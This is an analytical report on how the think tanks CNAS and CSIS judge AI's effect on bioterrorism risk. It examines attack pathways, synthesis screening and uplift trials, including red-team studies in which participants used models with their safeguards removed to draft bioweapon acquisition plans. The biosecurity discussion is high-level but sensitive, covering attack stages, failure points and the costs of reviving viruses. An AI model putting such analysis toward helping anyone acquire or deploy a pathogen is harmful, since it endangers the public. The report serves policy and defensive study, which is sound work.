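# How CNAS and CSIS assess AI and biological threats to US national security

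## The two think tanks and the basic terms

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) are think tanks in Washington, D.C., that study defense and foreign policy. Both have assessed whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes biological attacks easier and what the US government should do if it does. CNAS published its main report on the question in August 2024, and CSIS published its own in August 2025. A separate public health group at CSIS has also written reports. All of these reports address officials and lawmakers, most of whom are not biologists and have to rely on others to estimate the danger.

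### The institutes and their teams

CNAS says it develops "strong, pragmatic, and principled" national security and defense policies, and its work on AI began with military concerns. In August 2022, it announced a multi-year project on AI Safety and Stability to prevent catastrophic AI failures, improve the Defense Department's procedures for trustworthy AI, and study how governments might control the computing power that large models need (CNAS 2022). The announcement did not mention biology. Biological threats would most likely have come under the work on catastrophic failures, which CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability* extends to "unauthorized use" as well as accidents.

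Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, both of CNAS's Technology and National Security Program, wrote the project's report on biology, *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024). For a public discussion of the report, CNAS invited a deputy director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biodefense scholar from George Mason University and an adviser from the US AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CNAS later renamed the project, and CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* lists biological weapons in the project's first line of work, alongside cyber operations, nuclear stability and the financial sector. In November 2026 CNAS expanded its work on AI by launching an AI Policy Lab, and CNAS's *AI Policy Lab* lists Withers on the research team. Since November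 2022 CNAS has also had a task force on biotechnology and American competitiveness, led by former homeland security secretary Michael Chertoff. The task force's remit includes bioterrorism.

CSIS splits the work between two centers. Georgia Adamson and Gregory C. Allen of the Wadhwani AI Center, which deals with AI policy, wrote *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism: What Policymakers Should Know*. Adamson and Allen thank three colleagues at the CSIS Global Health Policy Center for their support, including its founder and director, J. Stephen Morrison. Both have since left CSIS, as Drexel has left CNAS.

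Morrison's center approaches the subject through epidemics and public health. Since spring 2023 it has run the Bipartisan Alliance for Global Health Security, co-chaired by former senator Richard Burr and Julie Gerberding, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. CSIS says the alliance has more than 60 members from the life sciences, public health, security, foreign policy, industry and philanthropy. The alliance sends its recommendations to Congress, the executive branch and nongovernmental organizations. Biotechnology is one item on its agenda, along with outbreaks, HIV and routine immunization.

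### The terms

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind chatbots, is a general AI system that answers questions and gives instructions in text. CNAS mostly uses the broader term "foundation models", which CSIS also uses for models of biology.

A biological design tool (BDT) is trained on biological data and predicts or designs proteins, genes or genomes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and its developers won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia announced in February 2025, was trained on more than 128,000 genomes and can assess existing genetic sequences and generate new ones. According to CSIS, it reportedly predicts with 90 percent accuracy whether mutations in a gene related to breast cancer are benign or possibly harmful.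 Such tools have clear uses in medicine, but they require some knowledge of biology, because the output is a sequence or a structure and the user must know what to ask for and what to do with the result. An LLM answers a beginner in plain language, so the two kinds of system raise different worries.

Uplift means how much better people do a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. To measure it, researchers typically give two groups the same task, one with the AI system and one with only the internet, and compare their scores. An LLM can give a correct and alarming answer but provide no uplift if an ordinary search would have found the same information. A measurement of uplift also applies only to the task tested, so people who write a better plan with an LLM's help have not shown that they could carry it out.

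Carrying out a laboratory plan depends largely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons concerns this skill. If it cannot be put into words, LLMs cannot supply it, and novices will keep failing in the lab however good their instructions are. CNAS points to two developments that could weaken this barrier. LLMs are beginning to help users find out why an experiment went wrong, which shortens the trial and error needed to learn the skill. Cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers and are often automated, could let people buy the skill instead of learning it. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard University, goes further, arguing that LLMs and open-source biological tools can already help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge".

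Commercial firms make DNA and RNA to order. A customer submits a sequence online and receives the physical material within days, at a few cents per base pair, the basic unit of genetic code. Synthesis screening is the check these firms run on the sequence and the customer before filling an order. The minimum check compares the sequence with the Select Agents and Toxins List, the US government's list of regulated pathogens and toxins. Federal guidance also encourages firms to look for any sequence of concern, meaning one that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether or not its source organism is on a regulated list.

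An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. After the download, the developer can no longer see how people use the model, cut off a user or take the model back, so any safeguard that relies on those controls stops working. Users can also train the model further, including on material the developer deliberately left out.

### The steps of an attack and the safeguards at each

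A biological attack is a sequence of steps, and failure at any of them can end it. An attacker must plan the attack and choose an agent, acquire the organism or its genetic material, produce enough of it and keep it viable, and then deliver it in a way that infects people. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese terrorist organization, attempted several biological attacks in the 1990s with a budget in the millions of dollars and a small technical staff that included people with advanced degrees. According to CSIS, it completed many of the steps, but the attacks failed.

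An invented example shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose that an attack has seven steps and that a group has a 70 percent chance of completing each, independently of the others. Its chance of completing all seven is about 8 percent. Help that makes one step certain raises this to only about 12 percent, whereas help that increases the chance at every step to 90 percent raises it to about 48 percent. Real steps are not independent, since a group that is competent at one tends to be competent at the next, and nobody knows the true values. Still, a general adviser that is moderately useful at every step could matter more than an excellent tool for only one. The sceptics' case rests on the same arithmetic, because improving the other steps adds little to the overall chance of success as long as one stays very hard.

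Adamson and Allen use a simplified pathway with steps numbered from 0 to 6 and place two safeguards on it. Synthesis screening applies at step 2, where the attacker needs physical strands of DNA and a company can refuse the order. AI model safeguards apply at all the other steps, where a model can refuse to answer questions about planning or carrying out an attack. In the four stages above, screening applies to acquisition, and model safeguards apply to planning, production and delivery. CSIS mentions physical security and management procedures as further layers but does not examine them.

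The number of steps a measure covers on this diagram doesn't show how broadly it protects. Model safeguards cover six steps, but they stop only an attacker who wants help from AI and uses a model that its developer still controls. An attacker with an open-weight model or a textbook can get around all six. Screening covers only one step but applies to anyone who orders DNA from a firm that screens, whether or not they use AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) bases its own advice on a similar diagram. In CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a line marks the transition from planning to physical work, and the center recommends layers of safeguards along the whole pathway, partly because they also work against threats that don't involve AI.

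### Sources of risk, and two ways AI could matter

CNAS distinguishes three sources of biological danger: accidents, states and nonstate actors. Nonstate actors are individuals, terrorist groups and cults that act without a government.

Drexel and Withers think that policymakers have underrated accidents. High-risk laboratories are growing in number and dangerous incidents are becoming more frequent, and they leave open whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. States, above all the Soviet Union, have done the most actual work on biological weapons, and the State Department has voiced concern about the possible capabilities of North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. Drexel and Withers still consider a large-scale attack by a state unlikely in the near term, because biological weapons are imprecise and can harm the side that uses them. Nonstate actors have tried repeatedly with limited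 success, because the weapons are hard to build and handle.

AI could affect each of these differently. An LLM might replace the expertise a terrorist group lacks. A state already has experts, but it might reconsider biological weapons if AI made one precise enough to spare its own population, a capability that Drexel and Withers call speculative. Accidents could become more likely if companies and countries race each other and put speed before safety, or if automated laboratories fail in the ways other complex automated systems have failed. The CSIS paper, as its title indicates, covers only bioterrorism. This difference in scope matters when comparing the two institutes, because a low estimate for one source of risk is little evidence about the others.

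AI could increase the threat of deliberate attacks in two ways, by enabling more people to carry them out and by making them more severe. CSIS ties the first risk mainly to LLMs, which could lower informational barriers for novices, and the second mainly to future BDTs, which could help design pathogens that are new or more harmful than known ones. The Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate risk and AI-assisted pathogen design the gravest long-term risk.

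The pairing of tools with dangers is convenient but loose. A BDT that helped someone get a dangerous sequence past synthesis screening would make an attack easier to mount without making it any deadlier. An LLM can assist both trained scientists and novices. The tools have also advanced since both institutes wrote. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, judged in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* that LLMs can now give meaningful technical guidance "across the pathogen engineering process".

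### The warnings of 2023

In July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that he saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI tools would "greatly widen the range of actors" with the technical capability for a large-scale biological attack. That period ended between July 2025 and July 2026. Because he was forecasting how many people would be able to attack, the absence of an attack does not refute the forecast. Testing it directly requires evidence of what people can do with the models.

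In September Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, was reported to fear that only a "small window" of time remained before AI brought a step change in what bioterrorists could do. On November 1, in a speech at the US embassy in London, Vice President Kamala Harris warned that "AI-formulated bio-weapons" could endanger millions of lives and even the existence of humanity. Her warning is about the severity of attacks and goes well beyond Amodei's sentence, which did not mention extinction or new kinds of weapon. CNAS quotes all three, along with a different kind of warning from Jeff Alstott, a former technology director at the National Security Council. He told a Senate subcommittee in September that the classified record held "fairly recent close-ish calls" in which nonstate actors had attempted to use biological weapons on a strategic scale. Outsiders cannot check that claim, and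 it covers attempts in general, whether or not they involved AI.

The Biden administration issued Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023, between Sunak's remarks and Harris's speech. On biology, it addressed the one physical checkpoint in the CSIS pathway. According to CSIS, the executive order instructed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to develop a new framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, in consultation with the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies.

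Drexel and Withers open their August 2024 report with the statements by Amodei, Sunak and Harris and ask whether those statements are true. They concluded that AI's effect on biological risk had so far been marginal. A year later, Adamson and Allen wrote that the barriers to bioterrorism were falling and that AI would soon make them fall faster.

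## CNAS in 2024: AI's effect so far is marginal

Drexel and Withers published their estimate when alarm in Washington was high. On August 2, 2024, eleven days before their report came out, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) described how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, had carried a box of test tubes onto the White House grounds. The tubes held ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration didn't measure uplift, because it didn't show what an expert like Casagrande could have found without the chatbot.

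Drexel and Withers reached a calmer conclusion, calling AI's effects to date "marginal" but its theoretical potential to make biological catastrophes more likely and more severe "very large". In announcing the report, CNAS (2024) emphasized that potential, warning of threats "far exceeding the impact of COVID-19". The report estimates that COVID-19 killed nearly 29 million people and that the 1918 influenza, scaled to today's population, would kill 70 to 150 million.

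### The framework from *Catalyzing Crisis*

Two months earlier, Drexel and Withers had also written a general primer on AI and large-scale disasters, CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024). It defines a catastrophe by the response it requires from a state. Emergencies and disasters call for a local or regional response. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response, and its effects are unmanageable or mismanaged at first, with large losses of life or economic damage. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization. Drexel and Withers focus on catastrophes, which they consider less speculative and closer in time than the existential danger Vice President Harris had warned of. On their definition, even a known pathogen could cause a catastrophe if governments handled the outbreak badly enough.

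The primer sets out four "dimensions" of AI safety that shape the risk of catastrophe. Drexel and Withers used these because they did not think they could accurately predict which AI catastrophes were most likely. The answer depended heavily on how people would build AI into high-risk fields, and in 2024 most of that work was at an early stage. Their biology report applies the four dimensions to laboratories, drugs and weapons.

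Most of the public debate is about new capabilities. CNAS's examples include LLMs that help users work out why an experiment failed, and AI tools that might one day optimize a virus for both transmissibility and lethality or target it at particular genetic groups or places. Scientists would have to solve several technical problems before they could make either kind of virus, and they may not be able to.

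Technical faults in AI can cause harm whether or not anyone intends it. An LLM's safeguards might fail and give a malicious user hazardous biological information. An AI tool might also encourage well-meaning researchers to pursue a promising medicine with unexpected harmful side effects. Testing only whether chatbots help terrorists would miss this second danger.

The primer's biological example of integrating AI into complex systems is the automated laboratory. It lists problems that have affected automation elsewhere and could also affect these laboratories, such as automation bias, in which operators trust a machine over their own judgment, and tight coupling, in which a fault in one part quickly spreads to others. Automated laboratories could also make it easier for nonspecialists to produce biological agents, depending on the safety mechanisms their operators install, so they could increase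 the risk of both accidents and attacks.

The conditions of AI development include competition between companies and countries, weak safety cultures and underinvestment in technical safety research. Here Drexel and Withers worry most about China. The primer cites the Chinese Communist Party's drive to accelerate AI, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of information about accidents. Drexel had made a stronger claim that May. Heath (2024), in *Don't Fear AI-Driven "Biosurveillance," Experts Say*, quoted him as saying that all of the most severe risks from man-made biological agents "are related to China". The biology report more cautiously calls the risks of racing "particularly acute" in relation to China. In both versions, the argument about China is an inference from its government's past behavior, and the report's summary gives no measurement of laboratory safety to support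 it.

The framework covers accidents and institutions, which a narrower study of terrorism would leave out, but it does not weigh one danger against another. According to the primer, the problems it lists are most likely to lead to catastrophe in combination, which makes it even harder to assign each a share of the risk. Any ranking therefore has to come from the authors' own judgment.

### The ranking

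Drexel and Withers say that policymakers have paid too little attention to accidents. This doesn't mean that accidents are more likely than attacks, or worse.

Among AI risks, CNAS is most concerned about tools that may soon help nonstate actors obtain biological agents faster. It ranks this above precise biological weapons for states mainly because it could happen sooner. Precise weapons, if they became possible, would "dramatically alter" states' incentives, and viruses optimized to spread and kill could be more destructive than anything a terrorist group can now make. Officials who accept everything in the report could therefore set different priorities depending on whether they are planning for the next three years or the next twenty.

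"Marginal" also describes only AI's contribution to biological risk. Drexel and Withers stress that gene editing, gene sequencing and DNA synthesis were already changing the risks without AI, and that some cloud labs do not screen orders for malicious activity, though most do. Biological risk could therefore have been rising quickly in 2024 even if AI contributed little.

Some experts have since become less sure about biological threats. The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory held workshops on biosecurity in 2024 and 2026. CGSR (2026) reports that in 2024 there was "relative clarity" about the dangers from state programs, accidental releases and malicious nonstate actors. By 2026 all of those dangers remained, but there was more appreciation of how uncertain they were. A workshop summary records expert opinion, so it cannot show that the 2024 ranking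 was wrong, but it does suggest that a ranking was easier to write then than it would be now.

### Two camps of experts

Experts disagreed widely about the state of US biosecurity, CNAS found, and most of all about whether nonstate actors could field a biological weapon.

The less worried camp argues that making, storing and spreading a biological agent is far more complex than most people realize, and that alarmed observers overlook many of the ways an attempt can fail. This is its best argument, because it would still apply if LLMs became excellent teachers. A group with perfect instructions for producing an agent would still have to keep it viable and deliver it. Whoever mailed anthrax to lawmakers and media outlets after September 11, 2001, had a deadly agent and got it to its targets, but Drexel and Withers note that the attack could have been considerably worse with a more effective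 way of dispersing the spores.

This camp also points out that no major biological attack has occurred in recent decades, despite constant warnings. This is weaker evidence because nearly all of those decades came before capable LLMs. The record shows how well the old barriers worked, but it reveals little about what would happen if one of them failed. Public records may also omit failed attempts, including the "close-ish calls" that Alstott described to the Senate.

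The more pessimistic camp relies on experiments in which scientists built powerful viruses, seemingly with ease, from materials that anyone can buy. It adds that the barriers of knowledge and technical skill appear to be shrinking. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) write in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study, that a university laboratory can resurrect a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while developing a vaccine against it can cost more than $1 billion. If that is right, money and materials will not stop many attackers. But the estimate is for a university laboratory, which already has trained staff and equipment.

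The two camps' best arguments are therefore compatible. Trained people may be able to build a dangerous virus cheaply while untrained people fail, and it is unclear whether a group without the skill can learn it or buy it. The Aum Shinrikyo case does not resolve this. Mouton and colleagues attribute the failure of the cult's botulinum toxin attack to a lack of understanding of the bacterium. An LLM might have helped if the cult lacked facts, but it would have helped much less if the cult lacked hands-on skill.

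Drexel and Withers do not say which side is right. They report much less disagreement over US biodefenses, which COVID-19 had shown to be inadequate against a large outbreak of any origin. They can therefore recommend precautions without first settling how likely an attack is.

### The studies behind "marginal"

Drexel and Withers cite four pieces of work, two from 2023 and two from January 2024, to support their claim that LLMs give would-be attackers only marginal help. All four are about LLMs, so they don't show whether BDTs, laboratory automation or competition between countries had already changed the risk. The report therefore has less evidence for its broader claim that AI's effects on biological risks in general have been marginal.

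The two from 2023 are a paper by Emily Soice and colleagues, *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?*, and Anthropic's account of its own red teaming, in which testers play the attacker to find out what a system can be made to do. Anthropic published its account in July, the month Amodei warned the Senate. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, summed up this early work in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the report of its own trial. Several groups, including Soice and colleagues, had shown that users could get models like GPT-4 to share information related to creating biological threats, and Anthropic had indicated that it found much the same with its models. It was still unclear whether the models made such information any easier to obtain than the internet did. OpenAI knew of only one study that had made the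 comparison, RAND's.

Mouton and colleagues organized researchers into 12 teams of three and had them play malicious actors planning a biological attack. Teams usually included a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of LLMs. The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilize a region and a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet and one of two LLMs. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on a written plan. The teams could use only English-language sources, and not the dark web or printed material.

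Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan's biological and operational feasibility separately, from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaw). The researchers combined the two scores using the geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with a 9 for biology and a 1 for operations would score 3, compared with 5 under an ordinary average. The lower score makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work.

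The plans written with an LLM were not significantly more viable than the others, so any difference in the scores could easily be due to chance. The LLMs produced some troubling answers, but these generally mirrored information already on the internet. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the LLMs available in summer 2023.

That conclusion is stronger than the study's design can support. The main comparison was between four teams without an LLM and eight with one. With so few teams, a standard statistical test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is nearly two standard deviations, or almost twice the typical spread of scores between teams, so an LLM could have made plans considerably better without the study detecting it. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that differences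 in the members' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to an LLM.

They also added three teams with unusual backgrounds to see whether prior knowledge changed how useful an LLM was. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and one had extensive LLM experience but no background in biology or operations. All three had access to an LLM, and no team with the same background worked from the internet alone, so their scores cannot show how much the LLM helped them. The study also did not measure how far the models were from being useful, which a policymaker would need to know to judge how long the finding would hold.

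OpenAI's trial was larger and tested individuals. The participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage from the initial idea to the release of an agent. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10.

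Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness, which measured whether answers included the necessary details, rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant. OpenAI also found no sign that GPT-4 saved time, made the tasks feel easier or led to more innovative answers. It warned that the completeness scores might partly overstate the gain, because LLMs produce long answers while people searching the internet do not always write down everything they find.

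The larger gain for experts is hard to interpret. Experts may have known better what to ask and which answers to trust, or they may have benefited from a model that did not refuse. The students, whose median age was 25, were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended. The company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

With about 25 people on each side of each comparison, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. If scores typically varied by two points, to take an illustrative figure, GPT-4 would have had to add about 1.6 points for the trial to have that chance of detecting the gain. That is nearly twice the gain the experts showed. OpenAI says that its sample could reveal only very large effects. But accuracy rose on almost every task, and OpenAI took this as a sign that its research model may help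 experts find information about biological threats. It summarized the effect as "at most a mild uplift."

The two studies make it unlikely that the LLMs of 2023 turned ordinary users into competent planners, but they don't rule out a moderate benefit. They also report averages, while the danger may come from a few unusually capable and persistent people, whom samples this small would probably miss. Neither study included laboratory work.

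OpenAI also concluded from the participants' search histories that detailed technical information, even about quite dangerous pathogens, was easier to find online than it had expected. The LLM added little partly because so much information was already on the internet. A low uplift score therefore doesn't show that the information was hard to find, and the level of danger can still be high.

"Marginal" fairly described the help that researchers had measured by August 2024, but the evidence was already becoming outdated because RAND had tested models from the previous summer. Drexel and Withers allowed for this by writing that LLMs "may soon" speed up the acquisition of biological agents.

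### Four capabilities to watch

Drexel and Withers do not say when that might happen. They call any attempt to predict exactly how and when catastrophic risks will develop "a fool's errand", because nobody can know how fast either AI or biotechnology will advance. Instead they name four areas of capability for experts and policymakers to monitor:

- **Experimental instructions:** how effectively LLMs and other foundation models can guide users through advanced biological experiments.
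- **Laboratory automation:** how far cloud labs and automated equipment reduce the need for experimental expertise.
- **Genetic susceptibility:** what research reveals about why some people are genetically more vulnerable than others to infectious diseases.
- **Precision engineering of viruses:** how accurately scientists can give a virus the properties they want.

Instructions and automation mainly affect who could carry out an attack. They also reinforce each other, since a novice with good instructions but poor technique could send the difficult work to a cloud lab. Research on genetic susceptibility matters mainly because it could make targeted weapons possible, which would appeal more to states than to most terrorists. Precision engineering affects how severe an attack could be. The report calls progress in susceptibility research and virus engineering "dual-use" because the same findings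 can serve medicine or weapons, so officials cannot treat every advance in these fields as a warning.

Virus engineering was still far from producing the "superviruses" described in public warnings. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that using AI to create a new virus that could spread between people was challenging at every phase, from design to building and testing. Designing a single protein is already difficult, and a virus also has to replicate, spread and cause disease.

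Drexel and Withers argue that policymakers underrate accidents, yet none of the four capabilities on the list directly measures the risk of one. Laboratory automation comes closest, but they define it by how much expertise it replaces. An official who followed only these four areas would learn little about the number of high-risk laboratories, the rate of dangerous incidents or the pressure on companies to cut corners.

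Tracking capabilities has advantages over predicting a date. A dated forecast like Amodei's encourages people to relax once the period has passed without an attack. Capability indicators aren't tied to a date, and officials can use them to see which kind of danger is growing. If laboratory automation advances quickly while virus engineering stalls, officials should shift their concern toward more people having access to known pathogens.

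The list gives no number at which anyone should become more worried, although "Thresholds" appears in the report's subtitle. Suppose the first indicator had read, "at least half of novices complete a specified harmless laboratory procedure with an LLM's help, when fewer than one in ten can do so with the internet alone." Researchers could test that, and officials could agree in advance how to respond if it was met. The actual indicator is models' ability to "effectively provide" instructions, and two people could disagree about whether the same results met it. Without a threshold, it is also hard to show that CNAS was wrong, since it can call almost any result early progress.

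Drexel and Withers had some reason to leave numbers out, because the research offered little basis for choosing them. OpenAI treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern and counted how many participants reached it, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew what size of effect would be meaningful. But two months before the CNAS report appeared, Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, presented both quantitative and qualitative frameworks for evaluating the risk. Even a provisional number would have given officials something to check.

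A later study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology problems than novices with only the internet. That is a large difference on a test, but CNAS's list gives officials no way to decide whether it is large enough to act on.

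## CSIS in 2025: the barriers to bioterrorism are falling

Allen (2023) made part of this argument in *Advanced Technology*, his September 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee. He said many dangerous activities were becoming cheaper and simpler, which put them within reach of nonstate actors, and gave armed drones, biological pathogens and forged media as examples. The Islamic State had bought commercial drones for roughly $650 each and modified them to carry explosives. In biology, Allen attributed the change to genetic engineering, especially CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that he said let "even amateurs" modify the genes of viruses. He mentioned LLMs only later, as a general problem for regulators, and called for licensing the most advanced AI models. The August 2025 report drops the licensing proposal but keeps the history of falling costs, and adds that AI will make them fall faster.

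### Costs and headcounts since World War II

Adamson and Allen write that the cost and expertise needed to develop biological weapons have been "sharply declining for nearly a century". They offer four cases as evidence:

| Case | People | Money | Aim and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US program, World War II | About 4,500 | $60 million over several years | State weapons program |
| Japanese program, World War II | About 3,000, including hundreds of medical experts | Not given | State weapons program |
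| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990s | Fewer than two dozen technical members | Millions of dollars | Terrorist attacks, which failed |
| Horsepox reconstruction, 2017 | Two scientists | $100,000 | Medical research, which succeeded |

Two Canadian scientists recreated horsepox, an extinct virus, from DNA fragments they ordered from a commercial company. They wanted to improve vaccines and cancer treatments, but horsepox is a close relative of smallpox. The journal *Science* reported at the time that reviving smallpox would "probably take a small scientific team with little specialized knowledge half a year".

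The numbers fall steeply down the table, but they measure different things. The wartime programs were meant to supply armies with weapons, so their size reflects what governments wanted as well as what the science required. Allen addressed this in 2023 by saying that experts at the time considered the US program roughly the smallest that could work. The 2025 report leaves that out and gives higher figures for the program than his testimony did, which put it at about 4,000 people and $40 million. Either set of figures would support the argument, but the difference shows how rough they are.

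The headcounts also mix whole workforces with technical staff. Aum Shinrikyo's technical staff was nearly 200 times smaller than the US program's full workforce of 4,500, but at least 20 times smaller than the more than 500 technical experts counted in Allen's testimony. Because the cult's attacks failed, its size shows only how few people could attempt an attack. A sceptic could cite the same case as evidence that two dozen people were not enough to succeed.

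The horsepox work is better evidence because the scientists succeeded, but they were professionals working openly and completed only the acquisition stage. It is also unclear what the $100,000 covers. CSIS describes it in one place as the cost of recreating the virus and in another as the price of the DNA alone, which would exclude salaries and equipment.

A fair test of the trend would track the price of the same task over time. Such a record exists for DNA, and companies have steadily lowered their prices. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review that Adamson and Allen dispute, also rate the barrier to making a known virus as only "medium", because it takes common laboratory skills and basic equipment. They rate the barrier to creating a new pathogen as "high". The history therefore supports a narrower claim than the report's section title, "The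 Falling Barriers to Bioweapons Development", namely that acquiring a known virus has become much cheaper for trained people. Adamson and Allen offer no similar record for production or delivery.

### What LLMs could do for a novice

Adamson and Allen mainly fear that "evil morons" with genius-level AI could soon do what once required evil geniuses. This claim depends on evidence that LLMs help people with little training, and most of the evidence they cite comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

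The executive summary repeats a phrase from OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, the safety report released in February 2025 with Deep Research, a tool that searches the internet and writes long reports. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It rated the tool's biological risk Medium, meaning that the tool could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. The rating would have been High if the tool could meaningfully help novices.

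CSIS then cites OpenAI's April assessment of two newer models, o3 and o4-mini, as a further warning. OpenAI said it expected its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future" and urged others to prepare for much lower informational barriers. But OpenAI was repeating a forecast from its February card word for word. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* also reported a new, less alarming finding: OpenAI's safety advisers determined that neither model reached the High threshold in any category.

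The February test results show why OpenAI was worried but did not rate the model High. One set of multiple-choice questions covered practical knowledge that people normally gain only by working in the field or trying a procedure themselves. Deep Research scored up to 72 percent, higher than most of the experts with doctorates whom OpenAI had tested but below the experts' consensus score of 80 percent. On open-ended questions about correcting faulty laboratory protocols, it scored 28 percent, compared with a median of 42 percent for 19 scientists with doctorates. Outside experts who reviewed the results and briefly used the model concluded that it would not fully enable the average novice to create a biological threat, a conclusion that Adamson and Allen do not mention.

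OpenAI's warnings continued that summer. In June, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that the company planned to convene nonprofits and government researchers to discuss the risks. In July, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls this a precaution and says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Adamson and Allen also report that the decision was precautionary.

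Their most striking number comes from researchers outside the two companies. A team from the nonprofit SecureBio, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the Center for AI Safety and a Brazilian university tested how well people and models could solve problems in complex virology experiments. According to CSIS, o3 outperformed 94 percent of the expert virologists, which does not mean that it answered 94 percent of the questions correctly. The test was also hard enough to remain informative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models were quickly approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind, but not on the virology test.

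This result challenges the idea that tacit knowledge will keep novices out, because it suggests that at least some of the skill can be put into words. But the researchers tested the model by itself. A novice would have to notice the problem, describe it well enough to get the right answer and carry out the fix by hand. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* similarly argues of its own tests that quiz scores are not enough and that developers should also run trials with people.

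Few developers had done so. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had reported its GPT-4 trial in January 2024.

### Anthropic's trials with Claude

Anthropic's trials come closest to measuring what Adamson and Allen need to know. According to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic employees and outsiders from Sepal, a contractor, had 12 hours over two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

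Claude roughly doubled the average score in both groups. The outsiders averaged 24 percent without it and 50 percent with it, and the employees averaged 27 and 57 percent. One employee with Claude scored 91 percent.

CSIS highlights the score of 91 percent and compares it with the 80 percent threshold at which Anthropic would consider that a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. It notes in parentheses that the average scores fell below the threshold. But Anthropic had set the threshold in advance for the average of the group using Claude, so it does not apply to a single score. More importantly, Adamson and Allen leave out that nobody in either group wrote a convincing plan without critical failures, and that even the best plan would have failed in practice.

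They also quote Anthropic as saying that the model gave better advice and made fewer mistakes in critical steps than earlier ones. In the next sentence, Anthropic says that the model still made several critical errors. In the trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about as well as the model before it, which is weak support for the claim that this kind of help was improving rapidly. Anthropic's analysis suggested that a fivefold improvement in a real-world test would mean significant additional risk and that up to 2.8 times would be acceptable. The measured improvement was about 2.1 times, and only on written plans.

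Still, doubling people's scores is a substantial effect. The GPT-4 trial found average gains of less than one point out of 10, although the tasks and grading were different. The 91 percent score also deserves some attention, since averages can hide unusually capable people, but the person who earned it worked for Anthropic and probably knew better than most how to get useful answers from Claude. In *Anthropic progress from our Frontier Red Team*, the company concluded that its models "cannot reliably guide a novice malicious actor" through key practical steps.

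When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its next level of safeguards for the first time. Epoch AI quotes its explanation that this was a "precautionary and provisional action", taken because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. According to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, expert testers had found "substantially increased risk in certain parts" of the path to a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped "many actors" from succeeding. Anthropic had not found that the model posed the danger, but it was less confident than in February, when it had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet sufficiently far below the same threshold.

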